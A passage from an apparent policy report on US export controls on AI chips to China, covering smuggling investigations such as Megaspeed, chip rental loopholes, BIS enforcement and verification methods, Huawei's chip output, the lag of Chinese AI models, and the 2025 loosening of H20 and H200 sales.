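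CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and carried out an in-person check in Singapore with local law enforcement in June 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, later told senators that Nvidia grew suspicious when Megaspeed wouldn't let Nvidia staff inspect servers still in their boxes. McGuire cites reports that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other suppliers after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

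In November 2026, the government confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). On 23 November, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for license applications covering anything under US export rules. It cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, which is a much lower standard than a prosecutor would have to meet. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS didn't claim that any diversion had taken place.

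Megaspeed and Nvidia both deny wrongdoing. Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to run a "comprehensive census" of its processors (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said after the listing that Singapore's own investigation would continue (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026).

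A census could show whether the chips were where they should be, but not who was using them. Their use was a separate question because renting them to a Chinese customer such as Alibaba was generally legal.

### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

Huawei also obtained processors by a route that didn't involve smuggling Nvidia chips. From 2020, the foreign direct product rule barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei without a licence. In October 2024, TSMC told the US government about a possible violation. Reuters reported that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a die it made for Sophgo turned out to match one in a Huawei AI processor.

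Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, and TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. In April, sources told Reuters that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. In June, the CNAS researchers described TSMC as under investigation and counted the Huawei chips it had made as a separate source of Chinese compute. CSIS, citing government officials, has put the number of dies for those chips at more than two million.

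The evidence that TSMC made the dies is strong, but what TSMC knew is much less clear. That matters because a company's liability for what a customer does with its products generally depends on knowledge, which includes ignoring "red flags". An order for a very large AI processor from an unknown customer might count as one.

BIS responded in January 2025 with a new rule for fabs. When a designer without approved status orders an advanced chip, the fab has since had to presume that it is a restricted data-centre chip unless one of several exceptions applies. Fabs also have to send BIS quarterly reports on certain customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert, explains that a November 2026 rule cut the number of ways to overcome this presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. This kind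 of control should be easier to enforce than a ban on resale, because very few fabs can make such chips and BIS knows where those fabs are.

### Renting chips outside China

Export controls apply when goods, software or technology move. A Chinese company that rents a processor in Malaysia over the internet doesn't move the processor, so for four years it could generally train models on chips it couldn't buy, subject to limits on military uses and on business with sanctioned companies. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) notes that BIS issued a policy statement in May 2025 on chips used to train AI models. Ordinary rental remained legal after the statement, so the smuggling estimates exclude it.

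The case for letting Chinese companies rent chips in data centers abroad was that an operator could cut off their access, whereas chips exported to China couldn't be recalled. Renting also kept the business with American companies. But the controls were meant to limit China's access to compute, and a Chinese company could use a model trained in Malaysia just as well as one trained in China.

On 19 November 2026, BIS put an interim final rule into effect to close the gap. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. The threshold is a combined 12 million points of TPP, or about 760 H100s at 15,832 points each. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between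 buildings. Operators that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies.

The same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It exempts companies with American headquarters that meet reporting requirements.

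BIS also makes claims in the rule about whether earlier rentals were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims "contestable". Only seven months earlier, Epoch AI had described such rentals as generally permitted. If BIS tried to punish operators for them, it would find it hard to argue that the old position had been clear.

EconoTimes reports that Chinese companies can still legally buy AI chips for use inside the United States, a gap in the controls that requires no smuggling. McGuire wants to stop these purchases and to require licences worldwide for large exports to buyers the US government doesn't trust.

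### What BIS had to work with

BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025 for all its work, which covers aircraft parts, chemicals, sanctions on Russia and much else besides chips. The servers in the Super Micro indictment were allegedly worth 13 times that budget.

CNAS reported that BIS's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms, even though the Russia sanctions and the chip controls gave the agency far more work in 2022. The researchers put enforcement spending at $55 million a year and estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases. In 2023, Fist and Grunewald noted that a single BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

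The White House asked Congress for $313 million for BIS for the 2026 fiscal year and $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, doubt that even the larger sum would be enough, and also blame outdated technology. They propose that BIS accredit private auditors to do much of the checking, since a small agency can't visit every data centre. No such system exists yet, and it would need safeguards against auditors going easy on the companies that pay them, a risk that Culpepper's accounting example illustrates.

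### What can inspectors verify?

An export control works only if someone can find out where a chip is, who controls it and what it is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that the American rules assume these checks are possible but provide no way to make them. Avellar and Grunewald rate methods for making these checks that could be ready within about a year. The ratings below are their judgements, not results from trials.

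| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | Rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | The paperwork matches an authorised sale | Forgery, and resale to others | Low |
| On-site inspection | Specific working chips are in the building | Cost, and staged equipment | High |
| Remote video inspection | Much the same, for less money | Faked or AI-generated video | Medium |
| Random return requests | A chosen chip is close enough to hand over in a day or two | Needs a register of chips and trained staff nearby | High |
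| Response-time checks | A running chip's approximate location | No information about chips in transit or storage | High |
| Stricter customer checks | Who owns the buyer | Mostly useful only before the sale | Medium |

Inspectors have to know what equipment they should find, but BIS's shipment records don't show what a data centre has today. Inspectors also have to check that the equipment is real. According to the Super Micro indictment, the defendants presented non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers at one inspection, after the real servers had gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. The researchers recommend checking that the machines run.

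Response-time checks use the speed of a chip's reply to estimate its maximum distance from a trusted server. The server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key built into the hardware. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because the signal may have taken a roundabout route. The method fails if someone takes control of the server or extracts the key.

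Avellar and Grunewald estimate that location checks would cost under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, which is trivial for Nvidia. Engineers have already tried a basic version on the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some form of location check.

In the alleged Megaspeed case, a response-time check would have revealed nothing about the servers that Nvidia's staff couldn't inspect, because servers can't respond to a message while boxed. A request to hand over a few of those chips would have been more useful. Location tests also can't detect a company in China remotely using a chip that is in Malaysia.

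It is harder to find out what a rented chip is doing. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But the data centres in those tests were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who try to disguise their work. Hardware that securely counts a chip's calculations would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and about four more years to spread widely enough to matter.

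### Did low salience starve enforcement?

The budget figures fit the theory that low public attention weakened enforcement. Congress gave BIS a large new job in a field that few voters followed, and enforcement funding did not keep up with inflation. Neglect seems a more likely explanation than cost alone. CNAS researchers calculate that several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to fines of more than $200 million, so extra inspectors would probably have paid for themselves. Companies that sold the chips also had little reason to lobby for tougher policing of their customers.

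The larger budget requests complicate this, because the White House made both before the November 2026 scandal, when mainly specialists and a few newspapers were following the subject. Press investigations and think-tank reports were apparently enough to make officials request more money, though only Congress can provide it.

More money for enforcement would also have left much of the problem in place. Even with the political support of the Cold War, CoCom did not stop the Soviet Union from getting much of what it wanted through smugglers and third countries. A larger budget would not change the fact that AI chips are small and extremely valuable, or that American officials need another government's permission to inspect a warehouse on its territory. More inspectors also could not have stopped Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, because no general rule prohibited it until November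 2026.

Low salience probably explains the agency's small budget better than it explains the smuggling. With more money, the agency could have caught more of it sooner. Megaspeed may be an example, since 17 months passed between the June 2025 check and its addition to the Entity List, but investigators may have had good reasons to keep a criminal case confidential.

The November 2026 rule gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) more to enforce by adding licence applications for five countries and for data centres around the world. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

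## Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

Even leaky controls could have slowed China down. Measuring the effect would require comparing China's AI industry with the unobservable one it would have built if it could have bought any chip or chipmaking machine since 2022. Analysts mostly compare China with the United States instead, which is a poor substitute because the two countries also differ in ways unrelated to export rules.

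Lack of money is the obvious alternative explanation for any slowdown in Chinese AI, since companies with less money buy fewer chips with or without export controls. American private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion against China's $12.4 billion, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. The private investment figures exclude state funding, however, and Egan (2025), in the CNAS report *Global Compute and National Security*, counts close to $100 billion going into Chinese chipmaking through one state fund.

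It's also unclear when the experiment started. Washington began pressing the Dutch to withhold extreme ultraviolet machines in 2018, and Chinese firms were already replacing American suppliers by then. Allen, the CSIS analyst, told The Wire China that in 2019 the memory maker YMTC had 800 employees working on this full time. For most of the period from October 2022 to April 2025, Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia's H800 or H20, so Chinese models from those years are evidence about a partial ban.

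AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), a guest essay, tries to describe how Chinese chipmaking would have developed without export controls. In its scenario, SMIC receives its first extreme ultraviolet machine in 2019 and buys many more, the Chinese state invests heavily, and SMIC is now a close second to TSMC in advanced chips. The 2019 delivery is a well-founded assumption, since the sale was under way when the Dutch government stopped it. But SMIC's rank is a guess, and it would put SMIC ahead of Intel, which owns such machines and is still far behind TSMC, so the machines alone don't make a company a leading producer.

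### Chips: Huawei, SMIC and the memory shortage

Huawei designs China's best AI chips and SMIC makes most of them. Epoch AI published the most detailed comparison with Nvidia in September 2026. All the output figures below are its median estimates.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| 2026 output in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
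| Trillion 4-bit operations per second, main 2026 chip | 2,000 | 13,500 |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is much weaker, so its total computing power is less than 4% of Nvidia's. The upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range is 6%. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about half the 8-bit speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

Huawei compares better on some other measures. If the 950DT costs around $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 around $40,000, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar but about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more when a company is serving a finished model. Huawei also connects 384 chips into a single fast system, compared with Nvidia's 72. But Huawei's software is less mature, so its customers probably get less of the advertised speed.

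Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in 2025 that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year, a quarter of Epoch AI's later estimate. Much of Huawei's 2025 output used processor dies that TSMC had made for an intermediary, and Lutnick may have counted only what SMIC could produce. He may also have been wrong, and he was defending the controls at the time.

Huawei's tightest constraint in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which BIS restricted in December 2024. Epoch AI breaks down the year's 1.5 million chips by the memory they use.

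| Huawei chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably a slower, cheaper kind made in China | 750,000 |
| 910C | Samsung HBM stockpiled in 2024, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of Huawei's chips depend on foreign memory, and half use no high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei sells the 950PR for reading users' prompts, the part of a model's work that needs the least memory bandwidth. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if smugglers brought in ten times as much usable HBM as China produced in 2028, Huawei's output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

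These estimates make the 2024 memory control look effective but late, since Huawei was still building chips two years later with HBM it had stockpiled beforehand.

Lithography sets a slower limit. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep that twofold lead through 2030 because China probably won't have its own extreme ultraviolet machines before then. Huawei could make up for low density with bigger dies, but a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect that ruins it. For the 950, Huawei instead cut each die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. According to Epoch AI, it did so because it had to rely on SMIC instead of TSMC and would have had to throw away too many of the larger dies.

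Huawei plans to quadruple each chip's performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. SMIC's next process should add only about 20% to density, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon in each package. Huawei later wants to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but the first AI chip built that way isn't due until 2030, while Nvidia plans to stack its logic in 2028. Projections that far out are uncertain and could be too high or too low, since they assume that both companies keep to their roadmaps and that China's memory makers hit their targets.

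Huawei's managers describe the present shortage in similar terms. In the summer of 2025, one executive claimed that Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the American curbs, as Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports. By October 2026, rotating chairman Xu Zhijun said that the supply of Ascend chips fell far short of domestic demand and urged suppliers to produce more, faster (Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026)). Another senior manager, Yu Chengdong, admitted that China's advanced fabs couldn't supply both phones and AI chips. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports a 60% price rise for the 950DT, but part of that comes from the higher cost of memory, not the controls.

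### Compute: how far behind is China?

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, counting the chips that China makes itself.

Two ChinaTalk analysts separately estimated China's total AI compute, without sharing their numbers beforehand. One added up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and foreign cloud rentals, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other estimated the compute needed for the work Chinese AI companies were doing, and got about 2.8 million. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the second analyst warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out, and admits to a good deal of guesswork.

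Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, while Epoch AI's smuggling study implies that all of China had roughly 2 million at the end of that year. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia cost $6.4 billion and holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. It has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that is currently the world's largest.

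These totals are based on the chips' rated speed, which ignores memory, networking and software. They also don't show how many of the chips are in use. In 2025 media reports suggested that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be idle, many of them in badly run data centres owned by state firms. AI Frontiers says the controls may have caused some of this waste by persuading officials that owning AI chips was a patriotic duty, though it calls the evidence weak. Idle chips are hard to reconcile with a severe shortage, but the reports predate the price rises of 2026, and chips in provincial data centres that crash often are of little use to a company training a large model.

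The compute gap may come partly from the controls and partly from a lack of money. Chinese companies bought H20s in bulk while those were legal, so they would presumably have bought a lot of better chips if they could. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), calculates that three million H200s, the Nvidia chip whose sale Washington later allowed under conditions, would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. That suggests the controls were withholding a lot of computing power. CFR overreaches elsewhere when it claims that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. On Epoch AI's figures, a hundredfold increase on Huawei's 2026 output would be nearly four times what Nvidia is making now.

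### Models: a lag of months

The gap in finished models is much smaller. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI measures this lag as the time Chinese models take to match American scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 145 in November 2025, almost seven months after OpenAI's o3 scored 147. The margins of error on the two scores overlap, so any single lag could easily be off by some months.

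That series ends in December 2025. A near substitute for 2026 is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI put this lag at four months on average between January and May. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the measure also includes American ones and excludes Chinese companies' closed models.

Other comparisons make the gap look smaller. Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% in 2026, down from at least 17.5 percentage points in May 2023. A gap of a few percent can still mean a lag of several months, because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test.

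In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. K3 lost to Fable 5 on most of the benchmarks even though Moonshot chose them. These results are consistent with a lag of a few months. American companies can also delay releasing their strongest models, and when they do, the true lag is longer than public tests show.

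If the controls had constrained Chinese labs more each year, we might expect the gap to have grown. It hasn't clearly done so, although Tang Jie, head of the Chinese lab Zhipu AI, has said it may be widening. Supporters of the controls can argue that even a steady gap may be an achievement, because China caught up with foreign rivals in electric vehicles and drones. But we would also see a steady gap if the controls did very little and Chinese labs were good at copying.

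### How a compute gap becomes a time gap

Simple arithmetic helps explain how China can be behind by a factor of seven or ten in compute but only months behind in models. The arithmetic is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened.

The compute that developers use to train the largest models has grown four to five times a year since 2010, according to EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, a reference wiki. Take 4.5. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute, growing just as fast, will have today's leading amount after the number of years *t* at which 4.5<sup>t</sup> = 10. This gives

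t = log 10 ÷ log 4.5 ≈ 1.5 years.

If a lab has a tenth of its rival's computing power and grows it fourfold a year, it would need 20 months to reach the rival's current level. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds about that growth rate for OpenAI's total computing power. At fivefold growth, the lab would need 17 months. A tenfold deficit is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

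**Better algorithms** shorten the time the follower needs to match the leader's old model. Egan reports that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves about every eight months, so a fixed amount of compute goes 2.8 times as far after a year. If both sides get this benefit, the leader advances just as quickly and the follower stays ten times behind in compute. But the follower's effective compute now grows about 12.7-fold a year (4.5 × 2.8), so it matches the leader's old model after 11 months instead of 18.

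**Imitation** helps only labs that are behind. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that labs with little compute are unlikely to out-invent rivals with more, because most of a lab's compute goes to experiments and those rivals can run more of them. Copying published or leaked ideas helps more. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 2 within seven months.

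The most useful technique is distillation, in which a lab trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and MiniMax may have collected as much as 100 billion tokens, or word fragments, of Claude's output. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1. Distillation works less well when the new model is small. R1 scored 80% on a hard mathematics exam, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 73% and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap by several times but doesn't close it.

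**Smuggled chips** reduce the deficit itself. Epoch AI estimates that they made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. If so, the deficit would have been about 50% larger without them.

The table puts the pieces together. It assumes, purely for the sake of the example, that imitation is worth a factor of three.

| Assumptions | Effective deficit | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 10× | 18 months |
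| Better algorithms on both sides | 10× | 11 months |
| Better algorithms, and imitation by the follower | 3.3× | 6 months |
| The same, with no smuggled chips | 5× | 8 months |

The estimated gap of about six months is close to the lag Epoch AI observes. The match is partly luck, because other plausible numbers would give four months or ten. But the estimate shows that a large compute deficit is compatible with a short model lag. It also suggests that smuggling shortens the national lag by only a couple of months, though it could help a single lab with a large stock of Nvidia's newest chips much more.

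Training compute predicts the performance of individual models poorly. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 80 times as much training compute as Kimi K2 Thinking but scored six points lower on Epoch AI's index. Grok 3 came out nine months earlier, which explains some of the difference, and xAI probably used its chips inefficiently.

The time gap between the best American and Chinese models also doesn't reflect much of what compute is used for. A lab that can train a good model still needs chips to run it for millions of customers, and distillation doesn't supply those chips. The controls may have hurt Chinese companies more in running models than in training them.

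### DeepSeek as evidence

Both sides of the argument cite DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose R1 model sank Nvidia's share price in January 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which had come out a little over four months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, compared with a "speculative guesstimate" of ten times as many for o1.

Critics of the controls say that a Chinese company, DeepSeek, matched the best American model with a fraction of the compute. They add that DeepSeek may have learned to be efficient because compute was scarce, in which case the controls helped create the rival they were meant to hold back.

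Supporters of the controls point out that DeepSeek trained R1 and its base model, V3, on Nvidia H800s (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). The H800 was legal to export only because the 2022 rule tested for interconnect speed, so R1 is better evidence of a badly drawn threshold than of what China can do without American chips. Supporters also quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". After R1 came out, DeepSeek had to restrict access to its paid service, presumably because it didn't have enough chips to meet demand.

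The complaint by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is good evidence that the controls hindered the company. He knew the business and had no obvious reason to make US policy look effective. But he complained before DeepSeek released R1, and the company then caught up with OpenAI's o1 despite the controls.

Egan argues that R1's efficiency was in line with known trends, since following always takes fewer resources than leading. Algorithmic progress alone can't explain the gain. If the compute requirement halves every eight months, a four-month lag behind o1 should reduce it by a factor of about 1.4, but Epoch AI's rough figures imply a factor of ten. Either the o1 estimate is too high or DeepSeek gained a lot from imitation and good engineering. Egan writes that many people believe DeepSeek used OpenAI's know-how, obtained through distillation or gossip at Silicon Valley parties. If so, chip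 controls couldn't have prevented that part of the gain.

DeepSeek has since moved some of its work to Chinese hardware. It plans to run its models at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The Straits Times reports that leading Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, still train largely on Nvidia chips.

A frontier model trained wholly on Chinese chips would be stronger evidence against the controls than R1 was. According to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026), one candidate is Zhipu AI's GLM-5, which codes about as well as comparable American tools. Another comes from the delivery company Meituan, which claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*,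 an analysis of remarks by Liang that leaked in 2026, leaves open whether Meituan's claim is technically plausible. Training one good model this way would show that it can be done, but not that China has enough chips to keep doing it at the frontier.

### What did the controls cost American companies?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to the news report *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). It now has very little. When the US government required a licence for the H20 chip in April 2025, Nvidia had to write off billions of dollars of inventory. In the quarter ending that July, its H20 sales fell by $4 billion from the previous quarter, and none were to China.

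Those losses would be large for almost any other company, but Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing in the same quarter was $33.8 billion, 50% more than a year earlier. In the quarter to July 2026, its total revenue was $96.2 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. Its forecast of $108 billion for the next quarter assumed no data-centre computing sales in China.

Critics usually warn that lost Chinese sales will shrink American firms' research budgets and eventually cause them to fall behind, but this is hard to believe of Nvidia while its revenue is doubling. Nvidia has also been selling into a worldwide shortage, so some of the memory and packaging that would have gone into chips for China presumably went into chips for other customers. But Nvidia is far from typical. A maker of chipmaking equipment that earned a third of its revenue in China and had no boom elsewhere might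 well have cut research. To find out, economists would need to compare research spending at firms with high and low exposure to China, before and after each rule, and separate the effect of the controls from the effects of the AI boom and CHIPS Act subsidies.

The controls may do more harm over time by driving customers and developers away from Nvidia. Huxiu reports that Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that being shut out of China was helping its competitors win both groups. Much of Nvidia's strength comes from software that programmers already know. DeepSeek has published tools that let developers use the same code on Nvidia and Huawei chips, which makes it easier to leave Nvidia and not return.

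The two kinds of control work against each other. Limits on chipmaking equipment restrict how many chips Huawei can supply, so Chinese companies still want American ones. Limits on chip sales stop those companies from buying American chips, so they turn to Huawei.

Brookings concludes that the chip controls should be looser. It argues that strict controls make sense only if superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental work) is close, and that AI progress had plateaued by February 2026. But progress didn't plateau, and American models have improved a great deal since then. The commercial argument for looser controls doesn't depend on a plateau, but it is much weaker if a lead of some months in AI is valuable.

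### Did the controls hold China back or push it forward?

McGuire, who helped design the 2022 rules, argues for the controls in *The U.S.-China Chip War*, a CFR podcast interview. He says that AI needs hardware, algorithms, data, talent and applications, and that hardware is the only one in which either country has a big advantage. He adds that chips are the hardest of these for China to produce itself because it lacks the machines to make them. AI Frontiers reaches a similar view from the results, finding that the equipment controls badly hindered Chinese chipmaking but the chip controls did not seriously slow improvements in Chinese models.

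To prove that the controls slowed Chinese AI, supporters would have to show that a lack of chipmaking machines, rather than of money or skill, is holding China back. The evidence so far is fairly good. Chinese output is weakest where foreign suppliers sell nothing, as in extreme ultraviolet lithography, and stronger where Chinese firms could keep buying, as in ordinary memory chips, which CXMT makes in volume with imported tools. But the comparison is imperfect because Washington chose to restrict the most difficult technologies, where China would probably have been weakest anyway.

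For the controls to have slowed Chinese AI, fewer chips must also have led to weaker models. There is less evidence for that, since Chinese models are only months behind. The clearest effect may be outside China. AI Frontiers found only one announced deal to install Huawei's AI chips abroad, for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government retracted it. By late 2026 Huawei was looking at Malaysia and Egypt, but Xu said the company had no plans to expand broadly overseas while it couldn't meet demand at home.

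The opposing view is that the controls sped up Chinese self-sufficiency. Its supporters often cite Huawei's rise, but market share is the wrong measure. Xu believes that Ascend has passed Nvidia in China, though Huawei gave no figures, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* also finds that Huawei has become China's leading source of AI compute, at least on paper. But Huawei would have overtaken Nvidia in China simply because Nvidia stopped selling there, even if Huawei's output hadn't grown. Supporters of this view need to show that China makes more or better chips today than it would have without the controls.

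The timing weakens the claim that the controls spurred China to build its own chip industry, because YMTC's 800 engineers were at work three years before the October 2022 rules. A better argument is that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers more demanding customers, which help a chipmaker improve. Before the controls, China's best AI labs had little reason to put up with Huawei's chips and software. Now they have no choice, and DeepSeek's engineers are writing software for Ascend. In 2023 Allen told The Wire China that the worst policy was to frighten China into replacing American technology while still selling it the tools to do so. He thought the original 2022 controls had done roughly that, so he objected less to the idea of controls than to the half-measures.

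Jin and colleagues counted how often developers copied code repositories for language models in order to work on them. Around major American policy events, the weekly average per repository rose by 0.143 copies for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. Chinese research also shifted towards ways of saving compute after 2022. These changes fit the idea that scarcity pushed China towards efficient, open models. But the study shows only an association, and both governments had promoted open-source AI before the chip controls tightened.

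Much of the disagreement may be about timing. If Epoch AI's forecast is right, the machines that China can't buy will hold back its chips until at least 2030, while any benefit from loyal customers and homegrown tools would mostly come later. Huawei's output in 2027 and 2028 will provide an earlier test, because once the stockpile of Korean memory is gone, that output will depend mainly on how much HBM China can make. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain far behind Nvidia even as that supply grows. If CXMT makes much more HBM than Epoch AI expects, the self-sufficiency argument will have the evidence it now lacks.

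## How were the controls loosened in 2025 and 2026?

The second Trump administration loosened the controls before the dispute over Chinese self-sufficiency was settled. In July 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, and in December it agreed to sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Both times it wanted a share of the revenue. Congress did not vote on either decision. The Chinese government kept most of the H200s out despite the US approval.

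### The H20 and the 15% share

The administration first tightened the controls. In April 2025 it stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 by requiring licences for them. Three months later, both companies said Washington would let them resume sales, according to AP News' *Nvidia, AMD to pay 15% of China chip sale revenue to U.S* (2025). On 10 August, Lowenkron and Sasso (2025), in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*, reported that the companies would give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for export licences.

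Officials only had to start approving licence applications for the H20, which takes no new regulation. The licence requirement stayed in place, so one administration official could tell The Wire China that the government had still "controlled a chip that was previously uncontrolled". That is correct, since the H20 needed no licence under Biden, but former Biden officials say they would eventually have banned it.

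The 15% share had a much weaker legal basis. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control act forbids charging a fee for a licence application. Nvidia said in its August filing, quoted in Capital Brief's *Nvidia beats earnings, launches US$60b buyback but shares fall*, that officials had "expressed an expectation" of 15% but had published no regulation requiring it. The company warned investors that any such demand might lead to litigation. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told Bloomberg that she didn't have to pay until she saw "a true regulatory document", according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales*. Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was meanwhile presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China. At the end of August, Nvidia had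 licences for some Chinese customers but had shipped nothing under them and owed nothing.

Trump was already considering a bigger concession. On 11 August he said he might approve a version of Nvidia's next-generation chip, the B300, with 30% to 50% of its performance removed. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, pointed out that even with half its performance removed, the chip would outperform the H100. Saif Khan, who helped design the 2022 rules, said that unlimited sales of such a chip would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy", because buyers could make up for the lost performance by buying more chips.

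### The H200 and the 25% tariff

The administration eventually decided to allow sales of an older chip, Nvidia's H200. On 8 December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping that autumn, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers and AMD could sell its MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' notes. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory.

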